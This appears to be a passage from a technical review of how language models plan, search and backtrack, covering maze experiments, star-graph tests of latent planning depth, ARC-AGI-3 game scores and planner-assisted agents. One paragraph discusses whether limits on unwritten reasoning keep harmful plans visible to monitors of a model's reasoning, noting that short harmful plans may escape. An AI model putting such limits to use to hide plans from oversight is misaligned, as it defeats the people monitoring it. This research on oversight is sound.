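In a maze, researchers can measure backtracking from a model's moves, without interpreting its words. In *BODHI*, Saha, Sharma and colleagues (2026) trained two models on 30,000 mazes with correct solutions, then added reinforcement learning on 12,000 mazes. They placed each model in 2,500 dead ends, where the only way to reach the goal was to reverse the last move, and measured the probability that the model would do so.

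| Model | After training on solutions | After adding reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.7% | 15.4% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 6.5% | 16.9% |

If the solutions contained no wrong turns, the models had no examples of leaving a dead end, which would explain the low starting figures. Reinforcement learning lets a model make its own wrong turns and rewards it if it still reaches the goal. This increased Qwen3-8B's chance of turning back more than twentyfold, but the model still usually failed to do so. The measured probability of turning back was zero at 2,422 of the 2,500 dead ends before reinforcement learning and at 1,824 afterward.

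The models also explored less after reinforcement learning, taking more similar routes across repeated attempts at the same maze. On another set of 500 mazes, reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-8B's success rate from 7.6% to 13.0%. But when software prevented the model from walking into walls, the version without reinforcement learning solved 62.6% and the version with it only 39.2%. Reinforcement learning had apparently taught the model to avoid illegal moves and turn back more often, while making it less likely to try different legal routes.

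Saha and colleagues found signs of better recovery in mathematics as well. They took the beginning of a correct solution, added an irrelevant step from another problem and let the model continue. For Gemma 3 12B, reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 11.5% to 16.2% with the irrelevant step and from 23.6% to 26.4% without it. Some of the improvement therefore comes from the model being better at mathematics in general.

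### Searching with an unreliable checker

A model that can backtrack may still fail to do so at the right time. For many problems, it can only estimate whether an unfinished answer is still promising, and small errors in these estimates can compound. If a checker overrates one kind of continuation by 10% at each of 50 steps, answers of that kind become about 117 times as likely as they should be relative to others.

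Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, study this problem mathematically. Their method, VGB, treats writing an answer as a random walk on the tree of partial texts. At each step, the walk can add to the text or go back, with probabilities that depend on the language model and the checker. They prove that this makes the method more robust to the checker's errors.

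A simple version of such a walk shows why going back helps. Let p(x) be the probability that the model's text begins with x, and V(x) the checker's rating of x. From x, the walk adds a token t with a probability proportional to p(t | x) × V(xt), or removes the last token with a probability proportional to V(x). Over a long time, the share of its time that it spends at a finished answer z is proportional to

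p(z) × V(z)

In the proof, the link between each text y and the text one token shorter has weight p(y) × V(y), and the walk chooses among the links at each point in proportion to their weights. A random walk of this kind is known to spend time at each point in proportion to the total weight of its links, which for a finished answer is the weight of its only link.

If the checker gives 1 to every correct finished answer and 0 to every wrong one, the walk reaches the correct answers in the same proportions as the model would write them, even if all the ratings of unfinished answers are inaccurate. Those ratings only have to be above zero wherever a correct answer is still possible, though bad ratings can make the walk extremely slow. In ordinary depth-first search, by contrast, a single false report of a dead end can permanently lose the solution.

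*On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (2025) also provides some experimental support for backtracking during writing. A method that checked the text as the model wrote it and backtracked when necessary produced more distinct correct test cases than any of the alternatives for the same number of checks.

### Does "wait" mean that a model is searching?

Reasoning models often write "wait" or "let me try another approach", but these words alone are poor evidence that they are searching. In one example from Lu and colleagues, QwQ-32B had to make 24 from 12, 13, 2 and 8, which it could have done with 8 × (2 + 13 − 12). It kept writing that it should try a different combination, but each time it went back to one of the same two attempts. It repeated this loop 90 times and ran out of tokens without answering.

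Models can also search without writing that they are doing so. Early in its training on Countdown, Qwen2.5-3B commented on its attempts, for example by writing that 8 × 35 was too high. Later it simply tried one combination after another until it found the answer. It had become better at searching, but would seem to have become worse if judged by a count of phrases such as "wait". *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that some models even revise their answers without writing any reasoning.

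A model is backtracking if it returns to an earlier point, restores the correct state and tries something new, whatever words it uses. Researchers can check this in mazes and Countdown, where software can identify every state. It is much harder to check in ordinary prose, where two attempts may use different words for the same idea. Even a model that backtracks may not search systematically, because it may lose track of other options. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's summary of its attempts at a game of 24 included only a few of the many combinations it had tried.

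## How many steps can a model plan without writing them down?

In the most direct tests, language models can work out between three and about eight steps of a route before they write anything, and the number has grown slowly as models have improved. A model can do some planning in the limited calculation before each token, when the text so far passes through its layers one after another. Researchers call this *latent* reasoning. It matters most for the first action of a plan, when the model has written nothing yet.

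### A star with three branches

The usual test is a *star graph*. Several branches of equal length leave one node, and the model has to find the branch that ends at a given target. Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, gives an example with ten nodes, in which the start is node 4 and the target is node 7. The model sees the links in random order, for example:

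4–5, 2–7, 9–1, 4–8, 10–6, 1–3, 4–9, 8–2, 5–10

Looking at the start doesn't help. Node 4 has links to 8, 5 and 9, and each of these leads on to one other node, so all three look equally good. A guess is right one time in three. Tracing back from the target involves no choices at all:

1. The only link at 7 leads to 2.
2. The other link at 2 leads to 8.
3. The other link at 8 leads to 4, the start.

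The first node on the path is therefore 8. A model could also follow all three branches forward at once, but it would have to keep track of three positions instead of one. After the first node, the path is easy to write because every later node has only one way forward.

### Why ordinary training failed

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) introduced this test in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*. They trained several models on 200,000 star graphs to write the whole path, then tested them on new graphs of the same shape. The models, even a pretrained GPT-2, did no better than guessing. They got about half of the answers right on graphs with two branches and about a fifth on graphs with five.

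The researchers blame the standard way of training, in which a model predicts each token from the correct earlier ones. For every node after the first, the model can find the previous node in the list of links and copy its neighbour, without using the target. To check that the models had learned this shortcut, the researchers gave them a random first node. The models nearly always followed that branch to its end, whether or not it led to the target.

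Once a model has learned the shortcut, only predicting the first node can still train it to trace the path back, and it gets no partial credit for that prediction. Suppose the model can choose among c operations at each of l steps, and its answer improves only when every choice is right. It may then have to try c^l combinations, which is 100,000 for ten operations and five steps. This problem differs from the compounding errors in LeCun's argument because the model never learns the right first step. When Bachmann and Nagarajan had models write the path backward from the target, even small ones learned the task.

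Later work shows that the failure depends on the details of training. Frydenlund reproduced the failure with two million graphs, and asking the model for only the first node did not help. But with two to five branches, all 11 training runs succeeded when the prompt put the question before the graph and kept each branch's links in order. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) describes further changes that let next-token models solve the task.

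Another remedy is to train a model to predict several tokens ahead. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, found that predicting two tokens raised accuracy from 50% to 100% on graphs with two branches. The model learned to attend to the target first and then trace back from it. On logic puzzles that the model must solve completely before writing the first token, predicting seven tokens raised accuracy from 10% to 87%. DeepSeek-V3 and some other leading models use this kind of training, so they may not share the failures of models trained only to predict the next token.

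The task also becomes easier if the model memorises the graph instead of reading it in the prompt. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025), Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues trained models on the individual links of one very large star graph and on some of its complete paths. The models could then find paths to targets that were not in the training paths. Their internal representations of the nodes reflected distances across the whole graph, which apparently turned a long chain of look-ups into something closer to a single step.

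### Mixing short and long problems

*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov, Pawar and colleagues, 2024) reports much better results with graphs in the prompt. The researchers trained a tiny six-layer transformer to name the next node on a path. Ordinary random graphs seldom require looking more than one or two steps ahead, and a model trained on them did badly on harder graphs. The researchers therefore generated equal numbers of problems for every distance from 1 to 20 steps, and the model trained on this mixture was nearly perfect at all of them.

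Experiments that changed the model's attention and measured the effect showed how it searched. For each node, the model stores a set of other nodes reachable from that node. Each layer merges these sets. If one set records that node 4 leads to node 2, and another that node 2 leads to node 7, the next layer can record that node 4 leads to node 7. The distance covered can double with each layer, so a few layers could in principle search dozens of steps ahead. In practice, a model trained on distances of up to 12 steps could handle distances of 13 and 14 but no more.

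Mixing short and long problems probably helps because a model can learn the short ones first and extend the same method to the longer ones. But Saparov and colleagues also used 883 million training examples and let every token attend to later tokens, which ordinary language models can't do. Frydenlund's runs with two million graphs suggest that more data alone is not enough, though two million is far fewer than 883 million.

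The models also succeeded less often as the graphs grew, and making the models larger did not help. But all of them were tiny, and the researchers acknowledge that much larger ones might do better.

### Three, five and seven steps

In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) tested how far models get without such a mixture. They trained each model on star graphs of a single size and asked only for the first node, so the model couldn't build up from shorter problems. They count each link between the start and the target as one step, which makes the example above a three-step problem. They left out two-step graphs, which a model can solve by naming the target's only neighbour.

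To compare graphs with different numbers of branches, k, they convert accuracy into a score they call skill:

skill = (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

Skill is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect answers. A model reaches a given depth if, for at least one of five branch counts k (2, 3, 4, 5 and 10), it beats chance by a margin that guessing would produce at most once in 100,000 tests. With ten branches and 100 test graphs, 26 correct answers are enough. The reported depth is therefore the greatest at which a model shows any reliable sign of planning, and the model may still be wrong most of the time at that depth.

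This generous threshold makes little difference for the trained models, which either solved nearly all the graphs of a given size or did no better than guessing.

| Model | Training graphs per size | Greatest depth learned | Numbers of branches solved at that depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer (1.6 million parameters) | 100,000 | 3 steps | 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10,000 | 3 | all five |
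| Qwen2.5-32B | 2,000 | 4 | all five |
| Qwen3-8B | 10,000 | 4 | 3, 4, 5, 10 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2,000 | 5 | 4, 5 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 5 | 2, 3, 5, 10 |

The small transformer's limit of three steps is consistent with the earlier failure, because the smallest graphs that Bachmann and Nagarajan tested required four. Even with up to 32 layers, it could not plan four steps. Larger language models handled more branches but could plan little further ahead. Qwen2.5-7B, which has thousands of times as many parameters, also managed only three steps.

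The last column gives reason to doubt that these depths are firm limits. GPT-4o solved five-step graphs with ten branches but failed with four, and Qwen3-32B succeeded only with four or five branches. If five steps were the most a model could handle, fewer branches should not make it fail. Whether a model learns the method in a given training run probably depends partly on luck, so more runs or more data might raise the figures. Xu and colleagues accept that more data could help GPT-4o, but think it is unlikely to remove the limit, partly because it did not do so for the open models.

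The researchers could not train GPT-5.4, so they turned off its reasoning and gave it three solved examples in the prompt. With the examples, it reached seven steps and failed at eight. Without them, it reached five. With examples and ten branches, it was right 100% of the time at four steps, 83% at five and 42% at six. These results are not directly comparable with those in the table, because GPT-5.4 may have seen graph problems of many lengths in training. The version tested dates from March 2026, and newer models may get further.

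### Evidence that models trace back

Models could apply a method to longer problems than the ones they could learn it from. After training on five-step graphs, the best models did better than chance on graphs of up to eight steps, but models trained directly on six, seven or eight steps never beat chance. The paper's summary gives eight as the limit, though one passage implies nine for GPT-4o. So five steps is mainly a limit on discovering the method, while eight is closer to a limit on carrying it out.

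When Qwen2.5-7B was wrong on longer graphs, 95% of its answers were other nodes on the correct branch, such as 2 instead of 8 in the example above. This suggests that the model worked backward from the target and ran out of steps before it reached the start.

Xu and colleagues also measured the small transformer's attention to the links in the prompt. With k branches, equal attention to all the links would give the correct branch a share of 1/k. On the four-step graphs, which the model could not solve, the correct branch's share was almost exactly 1/k, for example 34% with three branches and 20% with five. On the three-step graphs it solved, the share was much higher when there were three to five branches. With four or five branches, the early layers attended to the target and later layers to nodes nearer the start.

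With two branches, the model gave the correct one only about half of its attention, even when it succeeded. The researchers suggest that the model followed one branch forward and, if that missed the target, chose the other by elimination. The attention patterns are consistent with the model's errors, though such patterns alone don't prove how a model uses what it attends to.

The paper calls this method backtracking. It is reasoning backward from the goal, as in the four-room problem, and not search backtracking.

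### Chains of remembered facts

Another way to measure hidden reasoning is to ask questions that require several facts in sequence. "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" takes two *hops*, first to 86 and then to radon. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) required models to answer such questions immediately. Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions right, compared with 31% and 7% for Claude Opus 4, and 9.7% and 3.9% for GPT-4. No model did much better than chance at four hops.

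The hard part of these questions is using a fact the model has only just retrieved to look up another. Missing knowledge doesn't explain the failures. Claude Opus 4.5 did worse than Opus 4, although it knew 99.7% of the individual facts and answered 96.8% of the full questions correctly when it could reason in writing. If answering a two-hop question were no harder than answering its two parts separately, Opus 4.5 would have got about 99% right without writing.

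The scores for Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4 are higher because Greenblatt put the numbers from 1 to 300 after each question. This raised Gemini's two-hop score from 46% to 60% and its three-hop score from 18% to 34%. The numbers are unrelated to the question, so they presumably just give the model more room to calculate. Gemini's reasoning also can't be switched off, so Greenblatt had to use a workaround. He estimates the chance that hidden reasoning substantially inflated its scores at a little under 10%.

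Models can chain more steps together when the facts are in the prompt. When the prompt included a table for each hop and repeated the problem, Opus 4.5 answered all the two- and three-hop questions and over 75% of the four-hop ones. This may help explain why models manage more steps in star graphs, where the prompt lists every link.

The number of steps a model can take without writing them down also depends on the kind of fact involved, so no single number applies to everything it knows. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, found that the best models combined two facts about 80% of the time when the unstated middle answer was a country, but only 5% when it was a year. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, taught models invented facts. The models could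 not combine two invented facts, but could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one.

Longer chains seem to be much harder to learn. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues trained small models on chains of two to four hops. The training data the models needed grew exponentially with the number of hops, and the number of layers they needed grew linearly. *Physics of Language Models*, from November 2026, reports that even two-hop reasoning "barely emerges" in models with 8 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens of general text. The best of these models answered about half of the questions correctly, and most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when 500 tokens of background text came first.

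### Changing an answer midway

Some experimental models can calculate for longer without writing more by passing their internal state through the same layers many times before producing a token. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, from February 2026, examines one such model, with 3.5 billion parameters, on 260 multiple-choice questions. After each of 30 passes, the researchers recorded the probability the model gave each of the four options.

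In 32% of cases, the model switched answers after one option had led for at least three passes in a row, and the new option then led for at least three and became the final answer. Asked what starfish are, for example, the model first favoured "fish" and later "echinoderm". In 72% of these switches, the dropped option was the one closest in meaning to the question. The new answer was correct in 52% of the switches.

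The researchers call this backtracking and describe it as search, but it differs from backtracking in a plan. All four options were available throughout, and the model had no actions to undo or earlier state to return to. Its preference may have changed as it processed more of the question, without any option leading to a dead end. The results show that a model can correct an initial preference without writing out its reasoning, but they don't show that it can explore a maze that way.

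### What writing adds

A second experiment in *The Depth Ceiling* provides the strongest evidence that writing out steps helps. Xu and colleagues trained models to write the path back from the target, ending with the first node. For the example above, the answer would be "7 2 8". After only about 20 training updates, all four Qwen models solved nearly all graphs with 20 steps, the most the researchers tried.

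When a model is trained to write out its steps, it gets feedback on every step instead of only on the final answer. When it answers, it can build on the nodes it has already written, so it needs only one look-up per node and can continue for many more steps than its layers could handle at once.

Training a model with written steps can help it plan even after it stops writing them. The researchers gradually removed the written steps from the small transformer's training, starting with the first. The transformer learned to solve six-step graphs with two branches without writing anything, twice its previous limit. With three or more branches, it still managed only three steps.

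Written steps help less when each one is hard to work out. Saparov and colleagues also trained models to continue a written depth-first search, in which the next step may require finding an untried branch much earlier in the text. The models still had trouble with larger graphs. Tracing back through a star graph doesn't require finding an earlier branch, because the next node is always a neighbour of the last one written.

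Hidden and written reasoning can also work together. *Physics of Language Models* points out that a model that covers two hops per written step could in theory get twice as far, with the same amount of text, as a model that covers only one. Better hidden reasoning would therefore let a model plan further or write less.

This limit matters to people who monitor a model's reasoning for signs of harmful intentions. Xu and colleagues argue that if models can't form complex plans internally, they must write them out, where monitors can read them. Their results support the argument for plans that need many dependent steps. But a harmful plan may need only a few steps, and a model's limit on unfamiliar graphs may not apply to a subject it knows well.

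A limit of seven or eight hidden steps restricts how far ahead a model can look when it chooses its next action, not how long its plan can be. In a row of a hundred rooms with one exit each, the model never has to look ahead. But in a large maze, the right first turn may depend on a key 40 rooms away, and a model that can't write out its reasoning will often have to guess. GPT-5.5 solved far fewer of the image mazes described earlier when it answered without reasoning, which is consistent with this.

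## Does seeing the result of each action help?

Seeing the result of each action can help a great deal, but only if the model uses what it sees. Two models from 2025 did worse at the Tower of Hanoi when they moved one disk at a time than when they wrote out the whole solution. By November 2026, the best models could work out the rules of unfamiliar games by playing them and then solve nearly every level. They did best when the software let them keep their earlier reasoning from one move to the next.

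### What feedback changes

If the environment reports the state after each action, the agent can read the state instead of tracking it itself. A mistake, such as walking to a locked door without the key, then need not ruin the whole plan.

This changes the arithmetic of long plans. Suppose an agent makes the best move with probability p, and can undo any other move in one step. On average, each move then brings it at least 2p − 1 steps closer to the goal, so a goal n steps away takes at most

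n / (2p − 1)

moves on average. An agent that is right 90% of the time would almost never write all 255 moves of the 8-disk Tower of Hanoi correctly in advance, but with feedback it would need no more than about 319 moves on average.

The calculation assumes that mistakes are reversible and independent of each other. In Sokoban, many mistakes are permanent. An agent that makes the same mistake whenever it reaches the same state can repeat the same loop forever. Without a map, the agent also has to use moves to explore, and a wrong guess early in a large maze can add many moves.

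### The Tower of Hanoi, one move at a time

In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) tested whether models fail Apple's Hanoi puzzles because they have to keep track of the disks themselves. They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 puzzles with up to 8 disks in two forms. In one, the model wrote the whole solution at once. In the other, it moved one disk at a time by calling a tool. Software blocked illegal moves and reported the new position, and the model could see all its earlier moves.

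Success collapsed in both forms of the task as the researchers added disks. Feedback did not delay this, and both models began to fail with fewer disks when they made one move at a time.

In the Hanoi test, the models got stuck in loops. When they returned to a position, they often repeated the moves they had made there before. With 8 disks, this happened about 40% of the time. Schepanowski and Ling also found loops in the 8-puzzle, but their models could not see the earlier boards, while the models in the Hanoi test had a complete record of their moves.

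Su and colleagues also compared the models' choices with those of a perfect player and a player who picks legal moves at random. As the number of disks grew, the models' choices became less like either player's, so the models were neither following the solution nor exploring widely. A random player would eventually leave a loop, but a player with a fixed habit might stay in it.

The researchers suggest that a model writing the whole solution can reproduce a sequence it saw in training, but that this is harder when it must respond to each position separately. The models may also have reasoned less carefully when asked for only one move. The step-by-step test used versions of the models without built-in reasoning, and the researchers ran each puzzle only once. Their conclusion that apparent reasoning is mostly pattern-following therefore goes well beyond the evidence. The results do show that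 an accurate, up-to-date view of the puzzle was not enough for these two models.

### Games without instructions

The model knows the rules of the Tower of Hanoi, but it has to discover the rules of the 135 games introduced in the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Each game is played on a 64 × 64 grid with 16 colours. A game can give the player up to five action keys, an undo key, and the ability to click on a square. Nobody explains what the keys do or what the goal is. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

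The games contain no words, numbers or recognisable pictures, so a player can't identify a key by its shape. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them completed.

The score depends on how many actions the player needs. For each completed level it is

(h / a)²

where h is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed the level and a is the number the AI took. An AI that takes twice as many actions as people scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many would score 1%. A small bonus for beating people can make up for inefficiency on other levels of the same game. Later levels also carry more weight, so that the fifth counts five times as much as the first.

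Reasoning does not count as an action, so careful planning before a move does not raise a model's action count, but every experiment and unnecessary detour does.

At launch in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.4%, GPT-5.4 0.2% and Grok 4.20 0.1%. These scores are too low to be explained by inefficiency alone, so the models must have failed most of the levels. The foundation stops an AI once it has taken five times as many actions as people take on a level, which means every completed level earns at least about 4%. A model that completed every level would therefore have scored several times higher than any of these.

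### Seeing an effect without understanding the game

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 runs by the two models, which scored 0.43% and 0.18%. Coding agents compared each model's reasoning with a written strategy for the game, and people then checked the findings.

The most common problem was that a model noticed what an action did but didn't work out what it was for. In one game, the player has to turn a container and then dip it in paint to copy a pattern. Opus 4.7 knew how to turn the container by its fourth action and had seen the paint by its sixth, but it never worked out that it needed to use both.

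Models also mistook the games for ones they knew, such as Tetris, Frogger or Sokoban, and wasted actions following rules that did not apply. GPT-5.5 treated a game about key combinations as Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball against bricks.

The model could complete a level without correctly inferring its rules. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 actions while interpreting clicks as teleporting its character. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, but Opus kept clicking on the targets and never recovered.

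ARC Prize found that Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a wrong theory, while GPT-5.5 often mentioned the right one but did not stick to it. ARC Prize did not report how often each problem occurred. GPT-5.5's reasoning came from separate runs with a different setup, because its reasoning was not visible in the scored runs. Still, the examples suggest that most of these runs failed before long-range planning became the main difficulty.

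### Keeping the reasoning between moves

Part of the problem was the test software. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that the official setup deleted a model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its moves and brief notes, but once the record passed 175,000 characters, the software also dropped the oldest moves.

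OpenAI changed both settings for GPT-5.6 Sol. It kept the reasoning and had the model summarise the record when it got too long, instead of cutting off the beginning. The model's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average person in the foundation's tests would have scored 48% on these games.

The setup may therefore be part of the reason GPT-5.5 kept reopening questions it had already considered. The record of a game shows that a key turned an object, but not that the model had already ruled out three explanations. Without its earlier reasoning, a model has to repeat its whole investigation, whereas in the running-total task it could just recalculate the answer.

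According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that its official scores use one standard setup to make the comparison between models fair. It later began to report scores from two setups. ARC Prize describes the *standard* setup as a minimal one, the same for every company's models, in which a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The *adapted* setup uses features designed by the model's developer, such as preserving hidden reasoning and summarising long conversations. Unless ARC Prize says otherwise, neither setup lets the model run programs, so the adapted one improves the model's memory without giving it a planning program.

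The table shows how scores on the 55 semi-private games, which the foundation does not publish, rose over eight months.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 79% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

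Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports the November scores for the standard setup, giving Claude's in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* and quoting ARC Prize on GPT-6.2's in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The higher scores for both models are in ARC Prize's *Results*, a table that does not label the setups. Faisal (2026) confirms in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2's 100% came from the adapted setup, and Claude's 97.7% presumably did too. Claude was therefore ahead on the standard setup and slightly behind on the adapted one. ARC Prize uses a single run for each score, so a gap of two points may not mean much.

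ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the September model, on the adapted setup, needed fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The people were also seeing the games for the first time, and the foundation had not selected them for skill at puzzles.

The amount of reasoning mattered much less with the adapted setup. GPT-6 Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every reasoning level, including no reasoning, where it scored only 35.2% with the standard setup. If the model produced no hidden reasoning at that level, the adapted setup had none to preserve, so the gain must have come from better handling of the long record.

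GPT-6 Astra's notes in the standard setup also show it tracking state. In one game, it recorded the turn number, its position, the direction it was facing and that it was carrying nothing. In another, it wrote a plan to lengthen one part of a mechanism, retract a second and then shorten the first again. The plan undoes its first step because the retraction has to happen in between, much as the agent in the four rooms passes through B twice.

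A good record can also help a weaker model. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built on an open Qwen model that scored 75.6% on the public leaderboard of the foundation's competition, without internet access. The system tries a few actions at a time and keeps files of the rules it has confirmed and the guesses it has ruled out. But it can also write and reuse programs, and Frieder credits the score to many design choices rather than any single one.

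### When the key stops working

*EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent that has worked out the rules can give them up when they change. Each world has two rooms with a locked door between them, three keys, and a box in the far room that the agent has to lift. The red key matches the door but does not open it. The blue key opens it for the first 20 rounds, and then, without warning, only the green key does.

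An agent that brings the wrong key to the door has to go back for another. With only three keys, the search is small, but some of the worlds have other hidden rules. In one set of worlds, the agent can lift the box only if it has put down the key and shut the door. In another, the key unlocks the door without opening it, and the agent has to use the door again with empty hands.

EvoBelief is a system built around an ordinary language model, here Claude Haiku 4.5, which does not change during the test. It stores what it learns as rules of the form

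if C holds and the agent does A, then Y happens

For example, if the agent is at the door with the blue key and uses it, the door unlocks. The system revises its rules as follows:

1. Before each action, it predicts the result.
2. If the prediction is wrong, it proposes one or more rules that could explain what happened.
3. It tests them against later events or by experimenting, which uses up some of the agent's limited actions.
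4. It uses a rule for planning only after enough separate tests have supported it. The event that suggested the rule doesn't count.
5. If a rule later fails, the system narrows it or stops using it, and starts experimenting again.

The table shows success rates before and after the key changed, each based on 60 rounds. WorldEvolver, an earlier system, also learns from wrong predictions but does not run the same tests on its rules.

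| Hidden rules | Same model, no learned rules | WorldEvolver | EvoBelief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut the door and empty hands before lifting the box | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 62% → 95% |
| Unlock the door, then open it with empty hands | 2% → 0% | 7% → 17% | 78% → 82% |
| Easier control worlds | 48% → 50% | 20% → 27% | 83% → 78% |

EvoBelief did better after the change in the first set, probably because it spent many early rounds learning the other rules and later had to replace only one rule. The first two rows come from worlds that Wang and colleagues used while developing the system. In new worlds, EvoBelief solved 69.6% of rounds, compared with 1.3% for the version without learned rules. It did at least as well when the researchers swapped the names of colours and rooms, so it was not relying on what the names suggest.

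Without experiments, the system never gathered enough support for the most important rules, and its success fell to the level of the version that learned nothing.

These results show that a system can abandon a plan that has stopped working and find a new one, but they are weaker evidence about the language model itself. In these worlds, conventional software applied the rules to predict the effects of actions and combine them into plans. Haiku 4.5 on its own almost never solved the harder worlds. The system also does much of its learning between rounds, whereas an agent in a single long maze would have to recover before its moves ran out.

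### Learning the rules or planning the route

Discovering the rules seems to have been the main obstacle for AI systems in ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people, even on games the systems could solve.

In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write down the rules of each game as a program, check it against what had happened so far, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.4% on the public games, compared with 13.3% on the official setup. The researchers reran any game where the model scored below 80 with more reasoning and kept the better result, which raises the score somewhat. Their method improves planning as well as the discovery of rules, because a model with a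 working program can try out a plan before using any actions. We therefore can't tell from the size of the gain how much each contributed.

In the fully described key-and-door mazes, by contrast, the model has every rule and connection from the start, and the difficulty is the length of the route, which can run to hundreds of steps. ARC-AGI-3 levels are much shorter. The sixth level of one game takes people about 50 actions, and most people who solve a game need only a few minutes. The foundation does not report how many levels force the player to return to an earlier place. A perfect score makes it unlikely that GPT-6.2 Astra has general difficulty going back for something it needs, but it doesn't show how long a chain of such returns the model could manage.

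High scores on these games also don't guarantee that a model looks far enough ahead when mistakes are permanent. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 96.4% on ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026, yet GPT-6.1 failed some of Zhang and colleagues' small Sokoban puzzles even when it could see the board throughout. The two tests may have allowed different amounts of reasoning. Some ARC-AGI-3 games also let the player undo a bad move with a small loss of efficiency, which Sokoban does not.

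## How far do solvers, checks and task splitting extend the reach?

With outside help, language models have completed much longer plans than they can manage alone, including a Tower of Hanoi solution of more than a million moves. A classical planner can handle the search and state tracking, a checker can find mistakes for the model to repair, and splitting the task can reduce each call to a single move. But a planner needs a correct description of the problem, a checker helps only if the model proposes good plans, and splitting the task requires a method for choosing each move.

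### Translating the problem for a planner

La Malfa and colleagues released their system of PDDL-writing agents in December 2025 and revised it in 2026. It works as follows:

1. A language model called the orchestrator summarises the English request in a structured form, then writes the problem in PDDL.
2. A classical planner looks for a plan, and a validation program reports any errors.
3. The orchestrator reads the reports and chooses an agent to revise the PDDL. Each agent is a language model with a particular job, such as repairing syntax or looking for missing constraints. The orchestrator can also write instructions for a new agent.
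4. The system repeats steps 2 and 3 within a budget of four rounds, then translates the plan back into English.

The table shows success rates on four sets of PlanBench problems. Each model tried 50 problems per set in each of three runs.

| Problem set | GPT-5.4 alone | GPT-5.4 with agents | Gemini 3 Flash alone | Gemini 3 Flash with agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depots (moving and stacking crates) | 21.3% | 90.0% | 99.2% | 99.0% |
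| Logistics (deliveries) | 49.3% | 100% | 96.8% | 97.5% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 33.3% | 100% | 97.0% | 97.3% |
| Disguised logistics | 7.3% | 100% | 97.5% | 97.3% |
| **Average** | **27.8%** | **97.5%** | **97.6%** | **97.8%** |

The agents and planner more than tripled GPT-5.4's average but made almost no difference to Gemini 3 Flash, which had little room to improve. GPT-5.4's low average without them is odd, because GPT-5-mini, an older and smaller model, averaged 76.6% on the same sets without them. GPT-5.4 may have done little reasoning in these runs, in which case more reasoning might have achieved part of the gain without a planner.

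Translation can also make results worse. On SokoBench corridors of 90 to 100 squares, the system raised GPT-5's success rate from 34% to 40% but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 78% to 20% and Gemini 3 Flash's from 76% to 68%. The translation was probably at fault, as it was when Monti and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a planner. An exact solver helped much more in Guo and colleagues' swapping puzzle, where the model only had to give the solver the order of a few items.

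### A correct plan for the wrong problem

Suppose a model translates the four-room problem into PDDL but leaves out that the door to D is locked. The planner returns "move to C, move to D", which is the shortest plan for the problem as stated. The validation program accepts the plan because it also works from the PDDL. The agent then reaches the locked door and can't enter D. Both programs worked correctly, but they couldn't detect the omission because they had only the PDDL, not the English request.

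Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) measured how often this kind of error goes undetected in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*. They gave models the rules in PDDL and asked them to translate only the problem, with up to three attempts. Their system accepted a translation if it followed the rules, had a plan that passed validation, and was approved by a second language model that compared it with the English. The researchers then compared the result with a correct translation.

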